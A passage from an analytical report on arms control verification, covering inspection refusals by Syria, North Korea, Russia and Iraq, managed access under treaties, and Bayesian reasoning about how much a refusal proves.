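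The agency never formally asked for a special inspection, so the Board did not use paragraph 18. In May 2011 the Director General, Yukiya Amano, reported that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. He relied on its size and layout, its supply of cooling water, the uranium particles and other information. Syria had given a different account of the building but no documents to support it. The agency gave no such assessment of the three other places, where it had much less evidence. Syria had refused access to all four places, so the refusal cannot explain why the agency reached a conclusion about one and not the others.

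In June 2011 the Board found Syria in non-compliance for building an undeclared reactor, by 17 votes to 6 with 11 abstentions. The Board went further than paragraph 19 requires by making a finding about what Syria had done. The resolution had far less support than the one on North Korea, though the vote reflected Middle East politics as well as the evidence. Russia and China voted against it, and the Security Council took no action.

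Inspectors took samples at the three other places in 2024, the last year of Bashar al-Assad's rule. In September 2025 the agency reported that samples from one of them contained a significant number of chemically processed natural uranium particles. By then Syria's new government had allowed another visit and promised to cooperate, but it said it had no information that would explain the particles. The result makes a connection with the reactor more likely, but it does not show what anyone did at the site, which an inspection in 2008 might have shown.

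### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member may request a challenge inspection of any place on another member's territory, whether or not that member has declared it. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carry it out. The inspected state may not refuse, and it has a right and a duty to make "every reasonable effort" to demonstrate its compliance.

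The inspected state receives at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands. It can then dispute the site's boundary and negotiate what the inspectors will see, but it must give them access within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. This could leave it about five days to clean a building. The convention partly addresses this by requiring the state, within 12 hours of the team's arrival, to start recording vehicles that leave the site. The inspectors can check the records and watch the exits.

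Inside the site, managed access lets the state protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. If the suspected building is a laboratory that develops radar-absorbing paint for aircraft, the staff may remove papers, log off computers and cover sensitive equipment. They may limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals listed in the convention or their breakdown products, so inspectors could detect a nerve agent without learning the paint's formula. If there are forty rooms, the state may ask the inspectors to choose ten at random. In exceptional cases it may let only one inspector enter a room.

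A state that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to provide other means of settling the concern. It must also try to show that anything it has covered or closed has no connection with the suspected violation. In the paint laboratory, staff could lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a locked room from the doorway. The state may not use its right to protect secrets to conceal a violation.

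This duty is weaker than a reversed burden of proof. If the laboratory's staff refuse every alternative, the convention does not require anyone to presume that the building contains nerve agent. The inspectors report the facts they found and how much access and cooperation they received. The OPCW's Executive Council of 41 member states then considers whether the state has violated the convention. It can treat the obstruction both as a breach and as evidence, but the convention doesn't specify how much weight that evidence should have.

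Nobody knows how well challenge inspections would work under the Chemical Weapons Convention, because no member is known to have requested one since it took effect in 1997. Governments have preferred milder procedures. In October 2021, 45 of them formally asked Russia to explain the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent, and Russia replied largely with questions of its own. Drawing on cases like this, Chalmers and Wingo (2024) warn in *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* that formal requests for clarification are very public and that states can misuse the publicity.

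A challenge inspection would be even more public. The accusing government might have to reveal intelligence to name the right building, and if inspectors found no violation there, the accused state could present the result as proof of innocence. The accuser would also have to expect a request to inspect its own laboratories. These risks probably explain much of the restraint, so a state can reasonably doubt that anyone will ever request an inspection.

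### Treaties that make refusal easier

The OPCW's Council can stop a challenge inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours to block the request as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. If 11 of the 41 members don't vote to block it, the inspection goes ahead. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, an inspection instead needs at least 30 votes in a council of 51, as Chalmers and Wingo note, so 22 members can prevent it by abstaining. An accused state with enough support on that council could therefore avoid an inspection without having to refuse one.

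If the council approved an inspection, the accused state would have to accept it, again with managed access. The inspection area could cover up to 1,000 square kilometres, and the state could close up to 50 square kilometres of it, with no closed part larger than four square kilometres. It would still have to try to satisfy the inspectors about the closed parts by other means. These limits are useful because inspectors can look for the effects of an underground explosion from outside a small closed area.

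The test-ban treaty is not in force, because all 44 states that it lists by name must first ratify it. It gives its permanent staff a smaller role than the IAEA's. The staff would distribute data from a worldwide network of sensors, and governments would judge for themselves whether a suspicious signal was a test. If a government refused an inspection, the staff would issue no equivalent of the IAEA's report to its Board that it cannot verify compliance. Governments would have only the data and one another's views.

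The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which NATO and Warsaw Pact countries signed in 1990 to limit tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons, allows states to refuse some inspections. A state may not refuse an inspection of a site it has declared, but it may refuse a challenge inspection, which other parties can request for an area of up to 65 square kilometres elsewhere. If it refuses, it must provide all reasonable assurance that the area contains no weapons limited by the treaty.

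A right to refuse inspections makes more sense for tanks than for plutonium. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe allowed each alliance 20,000 battle tanks. Hiding 40 more in a closed shed would have added 0.2%, and satellites would probably have noticed the hundreds of sheds a government needed to gain much. The IAEA assumes that about eight kilograms of plutonium, which would fit in a small box, is enough for a bomb. A treaty can therefore tolerate refusals when a single closed site could not hide a dangerous violation. Russia stopped taking part in the European treaty in 2007 and withdrew in 2023.

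### New START and the missing warhead counts

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. Satellites can count missile silos and submarines, but not the warheads inside a missile's nose cone, so each side had to report its number of deployed warheads to the other every six months and admit inspectors to its bases. Up to ten times a year, inspectors arrived at a base, received a list showing the number of warheads on each missile, and picked one missile to check.

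Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, scored the verification rules of 31 arms control agreements and ranked New START second, behind its predecessor, START I. The treaty was still vulnerable to a government that stopped cooperating. The United States and Russia had suspended inspections by agreement in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States announced in August 2022 that it intended to carry out an inspection, Russia declared all its facilities temporarily exempt. It argued that travel and visa restrictions kept its own inspectors from reaching the United States, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023) in the *American Journal of International Law*. In November Russia also called off a meeting of the commission in which the two sides discussed compliance.

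In January 2023 the US State Department reported to Congress that Russia had breached the New START treaty by refusing inspections and by failing to convene a session of the treaty's consultative commission. The treaty allowed temporary exemptions from inspection, but the department said these applied only to particular conditions at particular facilities, and Russia had named none. It also denied that anything prevented Russian inspectors from travelling to the United States.

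According to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, the department reported that it could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the 1,550-warhead limit throughout 2022, and classed this as a concern rather than non-compliance. Russia had declared 1,549 warheads in September 2022, and American officials thought it was probably still under the limit at the end of the year.

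The United States had little reason to infer more from the refusal. Russia had closed every base to inspectors at once and blamed the dispute on American policy towards the war in Ukraine, so the refusal was not evidence about any particular missile. But Russia's count was 1,549 warheads, so adding one to each of two missiles would have put it over the limit, and satellites might well have missed the change. The refusal therefore deprived the United States of the evidence it most needed to check whether Russia was within the limit.

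Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023, and Russia stopped sending data while promising to respect the limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and withheld its own data and notifications in return. In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the U.S. State Department had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024, but thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. It conceded that inspections would not have removed all uncertainty. The treaty expired in February 2026, and nothing had replaced it by April, according to *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026).

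In this case the United States both made the accusation and judged it. The State Department based its findings on evidence from American intelligence agencies, much of it secret, and Russia accused the United States of breaches in return. A finding by the IAEA's Board carries more weight with other countries because governments with different interests have to vote for it. The treaty's commission could have given the two sides a private place to argue, but Russia had blocked that too. Mayhew and colleagues recommend using such bodies early, before public accusations make positions harder to change.

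### How much "not able to verify" achieves

The main advantage of the formula is that inspectors can use it truthfully without guessing what is in a room they have not seen. If the room turns out to be empty, their report was still correct. A state also cannot escape consequences by making sure that no proof exists. Concealment that would defeat a claim in a court that requires the accuser to prove it can still lead to a referral under paragraph 19.

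The formula also lets the state resolve the doubt by cooperating. A government may be unable to prove that it has no secret bomb, but it can open its sites to inspectors. In February 2023 a State Department spokesman told Russia that it needed only to allow inspections and attend the commission. Cooperation has helped even states that had broken the rules. In 2004 the IAEA learned that South Korean scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, and the Board called the matter serious but made no finding of non-compliance. Carlson attributes the failure to problems such as poor training and weak regulation, which the agency could establish because South Korea let it investigate. But cooperation works only if the evidence still exists, and Iraq had destroyed much of the evidence that could have cleared it.

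The main weakness of a finding that inspectors could not verify compliance is that it treats very different situations alike. In a guide to its safeguards, the IAEA explained that the Director General would report to the Board whether "technical or other circumstances" had prevented verification. A broken camera and a refusal of access could therefore lead to the same finding, though only the refusal suggests concealment. An innocent state protecting a genuine military secret may also receive the same finding as a violator. Managed access, which lets a state cover equipment and restrict entry to some rooms, makes this less likely because a state has a much weaker excuse for refusing it than for refusing an unrestricted search.

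A report that compliance could not be verified may also suit a violator. North Korea's nuclear waste might have shown that it had made enough plutonium for a bomb, which the Security Council would have found harder to answer with only a request. By refusing inspection, North Korea kept whatever plutonium it had and received a finding of non-compliance that left the amount unknown. Syria's refusals likewise gave it years to clean three suspected sites. A report of non-verification deters a guilty state only if governments respond to it about as firmly as they would to proof, which the Security Council did not do in either case.

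Inspectors who report that they are "unable to verify" compliance could be more informative by also stating what they can rule out. The State Department did this when it added that any excess in Russia's arsenal was probably small. Similarly, Amano reached a conclusion about the bombed building in Syria while withholding one on the other three sites. Governments need this information to judge how large a violation a refusal could be hiding and how hard to press for access.

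## How much a refusal proves

Some international bodies treat a refusal as evidence and others avoid doing so, but none of those described so far calculates how strong the evidence is. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, can be used to calculate this from three numbers: how likely a violation was before the refusal, how often violators refuse, and how often compliant states refuse. Nobody has reliable figures for any real treaty, but trying plausible ones shows which of the three matters most.

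### Bayes' rule with numbers

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a state is violating a treaty, given that it has refused an inspection:

P(violation given refusal) = P(refusal given violation) × P(violation) ÷ P(refusal)

The same formula works for compliance:

P(compliance given refusal) = P(refusal given compliance) × P(compliance) ÷ P(refusal)

Dividing the violation formula by the compliance formula cancels P(refusal), and leaves a simple rule:

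new odds of violation = old odds of violation × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability of violation divided by the probability of compliance. The likelihood ratio is the probability that a violating state refuses access divided by the probability that a compliant state does.

Suppose the probability of a violation before the refusal is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. If violators refuse access 90% of the time and compliant states 10% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 9. Multiplying the odds by 9 gives 9 to 9, a probability of 50%. If compliant states instead refuse 60% of the time, the ratio is only 1.5, and the probability rises to about 14%.

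Suppose 100 of 1,000 accused states are violating and 90 of those refuse access. If 90 of the 900 compliant states also refuse, half of the 180 refusals come from violators. If 540 compliant states refuse, violators account for 90 of the 630 refusals, or one in seven.

How much a refusal proves depends mostly on how often compliant states refuse. If the prior probability of a violation is 10% and 60% of compliant states refuse access, a refusal raises that probability to at most about 16%, even if every violator refuses. For a refusal alone to raise it to 95%, violators would have to be 171 times as likely to refuse as compliant states. Even if every violator refused, no more than about six compliant states in 1,000 could do so.

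A refusal supports a much stronger conclusion when other evidence is already strong. In the invented river dispute, the arbitrators thought it 70% likely that Upland's smelter had poisoned the fish, or odds of 7 to 3. A refusal with a likelihood ratio of 9 would raise that probability to 95%, and one with a ratio of 1.5 would raise it to 78%. This is why the European judges in *Al Nashiri* could reach a finding that a refusal alone could not have supported.

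The satellite photograph that prompted the request for access is already part of the prior probability, so a court that counts it again after the refusal will be overconfident. Courts can also overcount repeated refusals. If a government refuses access to three bases for the same reason, the second and third refusals add very little, but multiplying by a likelihood ratio of 9 for each one would make its guilt look almost certain.

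### Why silence should reveal guilt, and when it doesn't

Economists have argued that silence should reveal almost everything. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) modelled a salesman who can withhold information about his product, and found that buyers assume that whatever he withholds is unfavourable. Sanford Grossman made a similar argument the same year.

Suppose five states hold 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 tonnes of a banned chemical. Each can prove its figure by opening its store, and each wants outsiders to think the figure is low. If all five stay silent, outsiders assume the average, 2 tonnes. The states with 0 and 1 tonnes do better by opening their stores. The average for the remaining three is then 3, so the state with 2 tonnes opens its store as well. The average rises to 3.5, and the state with 3 tonnes follows. Only the state with 4 tonnes is still silent, so outsiders can infer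 that it holds 4 tonnes.

The argument fails if disclosure does serious harm of its own. Suppose opening the store would also expose military secrets, and each state considers that as bad as being suspected of holding another 2.5 tonnes. Opening would reduce the suspected holding of the state with none by only 2 tonnes, so it stays silent and so do the others. Outsiders then learn nothing from silence. If the states consider exposure only as bad as another 1.6 tonnes, the state with none opens its store and the average for the rest becomes 2.5. The state with 1 tonne could reduce its suspected holding by only 1.5 tonnes, so it stays silent. Outsiders can conclude that a silent state has something, but it could be 1 tonne or 4.

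For a refusal to count as evidence, outsiders also have to know that the state has the proof. Otherwise, they can't tell a government that is hiding its records from one whose records burned in a fire. The state must have something to gain from disclosure, too. Even a state with nothing to hide has no reason to open its stores if a rival would keep its sanctions in place whatever was inside.

### Secrets beside the suspected weapon

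Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why opening a site is often risky for an innocent state. An inspection can show whether a base holds banned weapons, but it may also show a rival how to attack the base or how weak the state's other forces are. In their model, monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the rival would do better to exploit what it learns. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than is safe, the two states cannot make a deal. If monitoring reveals nothing beyond whether the state is cheating, a deal is always possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the state can safely accept as much monitoring as its rival wants.

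The model does not estimate how often compliant states refuse, but the historical cases show that they have good reasons to. In 1932 the British Admiralty opposed international inspections because some of its stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level" and it relied on other countries not knowing this. Ministers also worried that France would see that Britain's promise to defend France was worth little. Inferring from Britain's opposition that it had a secret surplus of arms would therefore have been a mistake.

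How much a refusal proves also depends on the kind of inspection refused. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, but later decided it could not accept them itself. The United States and the Soviet Union eventually agreed to narrower inspections, which included a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Refusing the original proposal revealed very little about a state's missiles, but a state that refused the sensor would have had a much weaker excuse.

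With the earlier numbers, better-designed inspections might cut refusals by compliant states from 60% to 10%, which would raise the probability of violation after a refusal from 14% to 50%. Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention should have the same effect. But a violator can choose where to hide its weapons, and it will prefer military bases, where compliant states have the best reasons to refuse.

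### When refusing becomes expensive

A treaty that penalises refusals changes which states refuse, and so how strongly a refusal suggests a violation. Suppose that 40% of accused states, violators or not, have no unrelated secrets at the suspected site, 50% have minor secrets that they value at 20 points, and 10% have major ones that they value at 80. Inspectors would find a violation half the time, and a proven violation means a loss of 100 points, so a violator that opens the site loses another 50 points on average. Each state refuses if its expected loss from opening the site exceeds the penalty. The prior probability of a violation is again 10%.

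| Penalty for refusing | Compliant states that refuse | Violators that refuse | Probability of violation after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 60% | 100% | 16% |
| 30 points | 10% | 100% | 53% |
| 75 points | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A penalty of 30 points leads compliant states with minor secrets to open their sites, so the remaining refusals are better evidence of guilt. At 75 points, most violators also open their sites and hope the inspectors find nothing. Only states with major secrets still refuse, and because nine out of ten of them are innocent, a refusal proves nothing.

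The heavy penalty may still be worth having, because inspectors get into 90% of the violators' sites and catch half of those violators. But a body that relies on heavy penalties should not also treat a refusal as strong evidence, since the penalty has removed most of the difference in how often guilty and innocent states refuse.

Penalties for refusal also encourage states to make accusations to extract secrets, as with the two navies that each wanted the other's patrol logs. Such accusations weaken the inference for everyone. Suppose half of all requests come from rivals seeking secrets, and 2% of the states they accuse are violating, compared with 10% of the states accused in other requests. The average prior is then 6%, and a likelihood ratio of 9 raises it to about 36%, instead of the 50% it would reach without the rivals' requests. The ratio would probably fall too, because rivals would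 choose sites that contain secrets, and compliant states would also have reason to refuse access to those. With a ratio of 1.5, the probability of a violation after a refusal is about 9%.

Coe and Vaynman discuss one remedy, a third-party monitor that reveals only whether the state is complying. This works only if the state trusts the monitor to keep its rival's spies out, and American intelligence reportedly penetrated the UN inspection teams in Iraq.

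### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

Real cases in which the truth later came out are a useful check on these numbers. In the early 1980s the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, because radars in the interior could help direct interceptors. The Krasnoyarsk radar was more than 450 miles from the nearest border. Experts believed that the Soviet Union was preparing a nationwide missile defence, according to a press report of the time, *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*.

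The treaty relied on satellites for verification and gave neither side a right to inspect, so the Soviet government had no inspectors to turn away. Instead, it falsely claimed that the radar was for tracking objects in space. In September 1989, Soviet foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted to the American Secretary of State that it was an early-warning radar. A month later he told the Soviet parliament that the radar was "an open violation" of the treaty, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*.

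The Americans were right that the Krasnoyarsk radar was a violation but probably wrong about its purpose. Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), which draws on a book by two former Soviet arms control experts, attributes the choice of site to cost. A legal site in the far north, such as Norilsk, had brutal weather and no infrastructure. As insiders, the two experts might have preferred to say the Soviets were saving money rather than preparing for nuclear war, but Shevardnadze also told the Americans that the site was chosen for convenience and savings. The radar's location was strong evidence of a breach. The false explanation added little to that evidence and could not show what the radar was for.

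### Yellow rain

In September 1981 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, accused Soviet-backed forces in Laos and Cambodia of attacking villages and guerrillas with fungal toxins. Refugees described a yellow rain falling from aircraft and handed over leaves with yellow spots. UN experts interviewed refugees in Thailand that November but could not visit Laos, Cambodia or Afghanistan, where the United States also alleged chemical attacks. They neither confirmed nor refuted the charges, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the Record (6)* (1981). All three countries were at war, so their governments had reasons to keep foreigners out whether or not their forces had used chemical weapons.

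Meselson and Perry Robinson (2008) report in *The Yellow Rain Affair* that in January 1982 a British government scientist examined a sample of yellow rain under a microscope and found that it was mostly pollen. Laboratories in several countries later found the same in at least 100 samples. American officials suggested that the attackers had added the pollen to keep the toxin in victims' lungs, but it came from plant families common in Southeast Asia, and no two spots had the same mixture, even on one leaf. In 1984 Meselson and two bee experts saw wild honeybees in Thailand defecate in flight, dropping hundreds of thousands of similar yellow spots over an acre or more within minutes.

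A laboratory in Minnesota had reported toxins in some samples. An American army laboratory then tested 251 environmental samples and found none, and British, French and Swedish defence laboratories found none either. An American team that worked in Thailand from 1983 to 1986 questioned refugees again and found that some were repeating what others had told them. The United States never withdrew the charge.

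Meselson helped to establish the bee explanation, so he was a party to the dispute. Schiefer, a Canadian investigator who visited Thailand in February 1982, reached the opposite conclusion. In *The Possible Use of Chemical Warfare Agents in Southeast Asia*, he argued that no natural disease in the region could explain the illnesses refugees described. But he wrote before the bee study and the later interviews, and he acknowledged that refugees' samples were poor evidence. He thought neutral observers on the battlefields might find unexploded shells that would identify the poison. Bee droppings explain the yellow spots but do not prove that nobody used a chemical weapon anywhere in Laos, and the lack of access made it harder to find out whether anyone had.

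### The tunnels at Kumchang-ri

In August 1998, reports emerged that American satellites had photographed thousands of North Korean workers digging into a mountain at Kumchang-ri, about 40 kilometres from the Yongbyon nuclear plant. North Korea had frozen work at Yongbyon under its 1994 deal with the United States, and American officials feared it was building a replacement. According to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, the military crew that built Yongbyon was working at Kumchang-ri, and the dams and pipeline there looked capable of cooling a reactor.

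North Korea said the site had a national security purpose unrelated to nuclear work. In November it refused to grant access on terms the United States could accept and asked for compensation (*N. Korea Bars U.S. Access to Suspected Nuclear Site*, Los Angeles Times). It reportedly wanted $300 million. In March 1999 it agreed to admit American experts in return for a project to improve its potato harvest (*U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection*, Arms Control Association). The United States was also sending large amounts of food aid, which it insisted was unconnected.

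Fourteen Americans visited a North Korean site in May 1999, measured and filmed all the underground areas, and found almost nothing but bare rock. The State Department reported no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment there (Disarmament Diplomacy, *US Verdict on North Korean Facility*, 1999). The United States concluded that the tunnels were unsuitable for a reactor of the Yongbyon type and poorly designed for extracting plutonium, though large enough for a nuclear plant after substantial changes. The tunnels were still empty when Americans visited again a year later.

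North Korea had at least nine months to prepare for the first visit, so the inspection cannot completely rule out an abandoned plan. But the refusal was clearly poor evidence of a hidden reactor, and North Korea had an obvious motive to sell access, which the salesmen in economists' models and the British admirals did not share. Quinones, a former State Department official, had warned in *North Korea's Underground Construction* that the country put many kinds of facilities underground, and he urged an inspection before anyone drew conclusions.

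### Syria's chemical weapons

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. OPCW inspectors then found traces of nerve agent that the declaration did not explain. From 2021 Bashar al-Assad's government stalled talks about these gaps by refusing a visa to the inspectors' lead expert. It also refused to admit the OPCW team that identifies who carried out chemical attacks.

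That team worked from outside the country with samples, bomb fragments and witnesses. In 2020 it concluded that Syria's air force had dropped sarin on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017, well after Syria had supposedly given up its chemical weapons. The inference that Syria was hiding something was therefore sound, but the refusals were a small part of the evidence for it.

After Assad fell in December 2024, the new government invited the inspectors in. In 2025 the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might be connected to the chemical programme, compared with the 27 production facilities that Assad had declared. Some of the suspected sites may turn out to be irrelevant, but the estimate suggests that a refusal can reveal little about the scale of a programme, since a government hiding three laboratories and one hiding fifty might both refuse an inspector a visa.

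### Seven cases and no rate

The table adds three cases from other parts of the report.

| Case | Suspicion | Refusal | Later finding | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, Krasnoyarsk, 1980s | Radar for a nationwide missile defence | False explanation | Illegal early-warning radar, apparently built inland to save money | Arms Control Wonk |
| Laos and Cambodia, 1981 | Attacks with fungal toxins | UN experts could not visit | Yellow samples were bee droppings; no reliable evidence of toxin attacks | Meselson and Perry Robinson |
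| North Korea, two waste sites, 1993 | Undeclared plutonium | Special inspection refused | Inspectors never entered; amount unknown | IAEA |
| North Korea, Kumchang-ri, 1998 | Hidden reactor or plutonium plant | Access refused without payment | Empty tunnels | Disarmament Diplomacy |
| Syria, Dair Alzour, from 2008 | Secret reactor and three related sites | Return visit and access to the three sites refused | Reactor very likely; uranium particles at one other site | IAEA |
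| Syria, chemical weapons, from 2014 | Incomplete declaration | Investigators and an expert kept out | Sarin attack in 2017; more than 100 sites to check | OPCW |
| Iraq, 1991–2003 | Hidden weapons of mass destruction | Inspections obstructed | No such weapons by 2003 | Coe and Vaynman |

On a generous count, the suspected state was violating its obligations in four of the seven cases (57%): Krasnoyarsk, the North Korean waste sites, Dair Alzour and Syria's chemical weapons. With so few cases, even if they were a random sample of all refusals, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 90%. If the count includes only cases where the specific suspicion turned out to be correct, Krasnoyarsk probably doesn't qualify, and the waste sites are unresolved because nobody saw inside them.

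The sample is also far from random. These cases are famous because a powerful government cared about them, and in several the truth emerged only after an unusual event such as Soviet reform, the invasion of Iraq or Assad's fall. The list would therefore miss violators that kept their secrets and innocent states whose accusers lost interest. Two of the governments appear twice, so the cases are not independent.

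Even a complete list of refusals would not show how strongly a refusal points to a violation. Suppose four of five violators refused inspection, and so did three compliant states. If there were only four compliant states, they refused 75% of the time, and the likelihood ratio is barely above 1. If there were 300, they refused 1% of the time, and the ratio is 80. The list of seven refusals is the same in both cases, so researchers would also need to count the states that let inspectors in, including those whose inspections were too uneventful to make the news.

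## Iraq: what happened when a state had to prove it was disarmed

For much of the 1990s Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors, and many governments concluded that it was hiding an arsenal. American and British troops invaded in March 2003 and found none. The obstruction only partly explains the mistake. The Security Council had required Iraq to account for every banned weapon it had made, and Iraq had secretly destroyed both the weapons and many of the records. By the winter before the war, inspectors could visit nearly any site they chose, but the American and British governments still treated any weapons Iraq could not account for as weapons it still had.

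### What Resolution 687 required

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)* set the terms of the ceasefire after a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Iraq had 15 days to declare the location, amount and type of all its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres and its nuclear weapons material. Iraq had to give all of these up for destruction or removal "under international supervision". A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would check the chemical, biological and missile declarations, and the IAEA would check the nuclear one.

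Sanctions enforced these duties. The ban on buying Iraqi oil and other exports would lapse only when the Council agreed that Iraq had done everything required. Any of the five permanent members can veto a Council decision, so one unconvinced government could keep the ban in place. If inspectors could not confirm Iraq's figures, the sanctions continued even if no weapons had been found, which put the burden of proof on Iraq.

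The resolution set no standard of proof, so Iraq could not know how much evidence would be enough. In 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) and required it to define Iraq's remaining tasks precisely. UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003) interprets this requirement as a protection against demands that grew each time Iraq met one. It also acknowledges that the inspectors could usually describe a gap in the evidence more easily than they could list every way to close it.

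### The anthrax account

UNSCOM and UNMOVIC checked Iraq's declarations by drawing up a material balance, which compares what a state made or imported with what it can show was used or destroyed. Iraq grew anthrax bacteria, for example, in steel fermenters on largely imported nutrient mixtures called growth media. Inspectors could therefore compare Iraq's figures with the capacity of its fermenters and the amount of missing growth media.

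Iraq declared that it had made 8,445 litres of anthrax, nearly all of it in 1990 at a plant called Al Hakam. It said it had filled 50 bombs and five missile warheads, and had destroyed the remaining 3,400 litres or so at Al Hakam in July and August 1991. The plant's 1990 annual report supported the production figure for that year. UNSCOM found live anthrax at the disposal site but could not tell from its samples how much Iraq had poured there.

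UNSCOM calculated that Iraq's equipment could have produced 22,000 to 39,000 litres, and that the missing growth media would have been enough for 15,000 to 25,000. These estimates of what Iraq could have made did not show that it had made that much.

UNMOVIC's estimate, completed on 6 March 2003, was lower and rested on more specific evidence. UNMOVIC had information it considered credible that Iraq held 7,000 litres more biological agent during the Gulf War than it had declared, and it thought the extra was most likely anthrax. Iraq had planned to spray anthrax from 12 aircraft fuel tanks, which would have needed more than 24,000 litres, so Iraq's claim that it stopped production at the end of 1990 was implausible. UNSCOM had also found traces of anthrax in equipment at a vaccine plant that Iraq said had never made anthrax. The fermenters at the two plants could have produced about 7,000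 litres in the first two weeks of January 1991. That would have used about 140 kilograms of yeast extract, and Iraq had reported 167 kilograms lost or stolen.

| Entry | Litres of anthrax | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Declared production | 8,445 | Iraq's declaration |
| Declared use, mostly in weapons | About 5,000 | Declared production minus the remainder |
| Declared remainder | About 3,400 | Iraq's declaration |
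| Suspected undeclared production | About 7,000 | UNMOVIC |
| Bulk anthrax that might still exist | About 10,000 | UNMOVIC |

The last figure is close to the sum of the two above it, but UNMOVIC reached it from separate information that Iraq had moved bulk anthrax away from Al Hakam during the war. The inspectors thought it unlikely that Iraq had brought the anthrax back in July 1991, when staff at Al Hakam were removing signs of the weapons programme and could expect inspectors at any time. They concluded that the destruction Iraq described had very probably not happened, and stated a "strong presumption" that about 10,000 litres "was not destroyed and may still exist".

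That last step was weaker than the rest. The evidence suggested that Iraq had not destroyed the anthrax where and when it claimed, but Iraq could have destroyed it somewhere else.

### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the invasion, the United States and its allies set up the Iraq Survey Group to search for weapons and question the people who had made them. *Bulk BW Agents*, an annex to the group's 2004 report, concluded that Iraq had probably made thousands of litres more anthrax than it declared. A former member of the programme said that the undeclared production had used about 550 kilograms of peptone (a growth medium) that Iraq had reported "lost". Another Iraqi said that work had continued until the day before the Gulf War began in January 1991. UNMOVIC had been right about the extra production and probably about the vaccine plant.

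Iraq had also disposed of anthrax at places it never declared. A scientist said Iraq had destroyed three tonnes at Al Aziziyah, a bombing range. Other staff had dumped some in the desert near An Nibai and some at Radwaniyah, within sight of a presidential palace. The Survey Group judged that there was "only a very small chance" that Iraq had kept any of the undeclared anthrax until 2003, though it could not prove that Iraq had destroyed it all.

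Even with Iraq under occupation and the scientists available for questioning, the investigators could not complete the material balance. In the Iraq Survey Group's *Biological Warfare*, a chapter of the same report, they wrote that they still did not know how much of each agent Iraq had made, put into weapons or destroyed, or how many weapons contained each agent. Accounts of individual tanks also conflicted. One participant said that three tanks had been destroyed at the bombing range, but he came to believe that one was still there because the range officer's logbook listed only two. Another Iraqi said that workers had dug up parts of a third tank just before the war.

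The count of biological bombs shows how bad paperwork can create a gap. Iraq declared that it had filled and destroyed 157, and by March 2003 UNMOVIC had accounted for 128, leaving 29 missing. Mahmud Bilal, the scientist who had directed the destruction, later said that the figure of 157 came from an officer's diary and was wrong, and that the number was 133 or 134. If he was right, most of the missing bombs had never existed, though the Survey Group could not rule out that up to 25 remained undiscovered.

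Gaps also occur in countries that keep much better records. In 1996 the US Department of Energy reported that its books showed 2.8 tonnes more plutonium than it could find in its stores, and attributed such differences largely to measurement and accounting problems.

### Why Iraq had no proof

In April 1991 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of the arms industry, decided to declare only part of the arsenal. Officials had drawn up options ranging from full disclosure to hiding everything, and most expected the inspectors to stay for only a couple of months. Iraq declared some of its chemical weapons and missiles but denied having biological or nuclear weapons programmes.

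In late June Iraqi guards fired warning shots over IAEA inspectors, who still brought back photographs of hidden uranium enrichment equipment. The leadership feared another war. Bilal said he received an order to destroy all the hidden chemical and biological munitions within 48 hours. His teams blew up the bombs and warheads. Rihab Taha, the head of the bacterial programme, said Kamel had also ordered the destruction of all the biological agents and the documents about them.

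Iraq thus got rid of most of its banned weapons but broke the rule that inspectors had to supervise their destruction. Because the operation was meant to be secret, it left little evidence that Iraq could use later. The Survey Group reported, for example, that Iraq had made 75 long-range missile warheads for chemical and biological agents. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of 30, and their fate was never in dispute. Iraq destroyed the other 45 in secret, and inspectors spent years recovering fragments to confirm the number. They could not determine from the fragments how many warheads had contained anthrax, because nobody had kept records of the filling.

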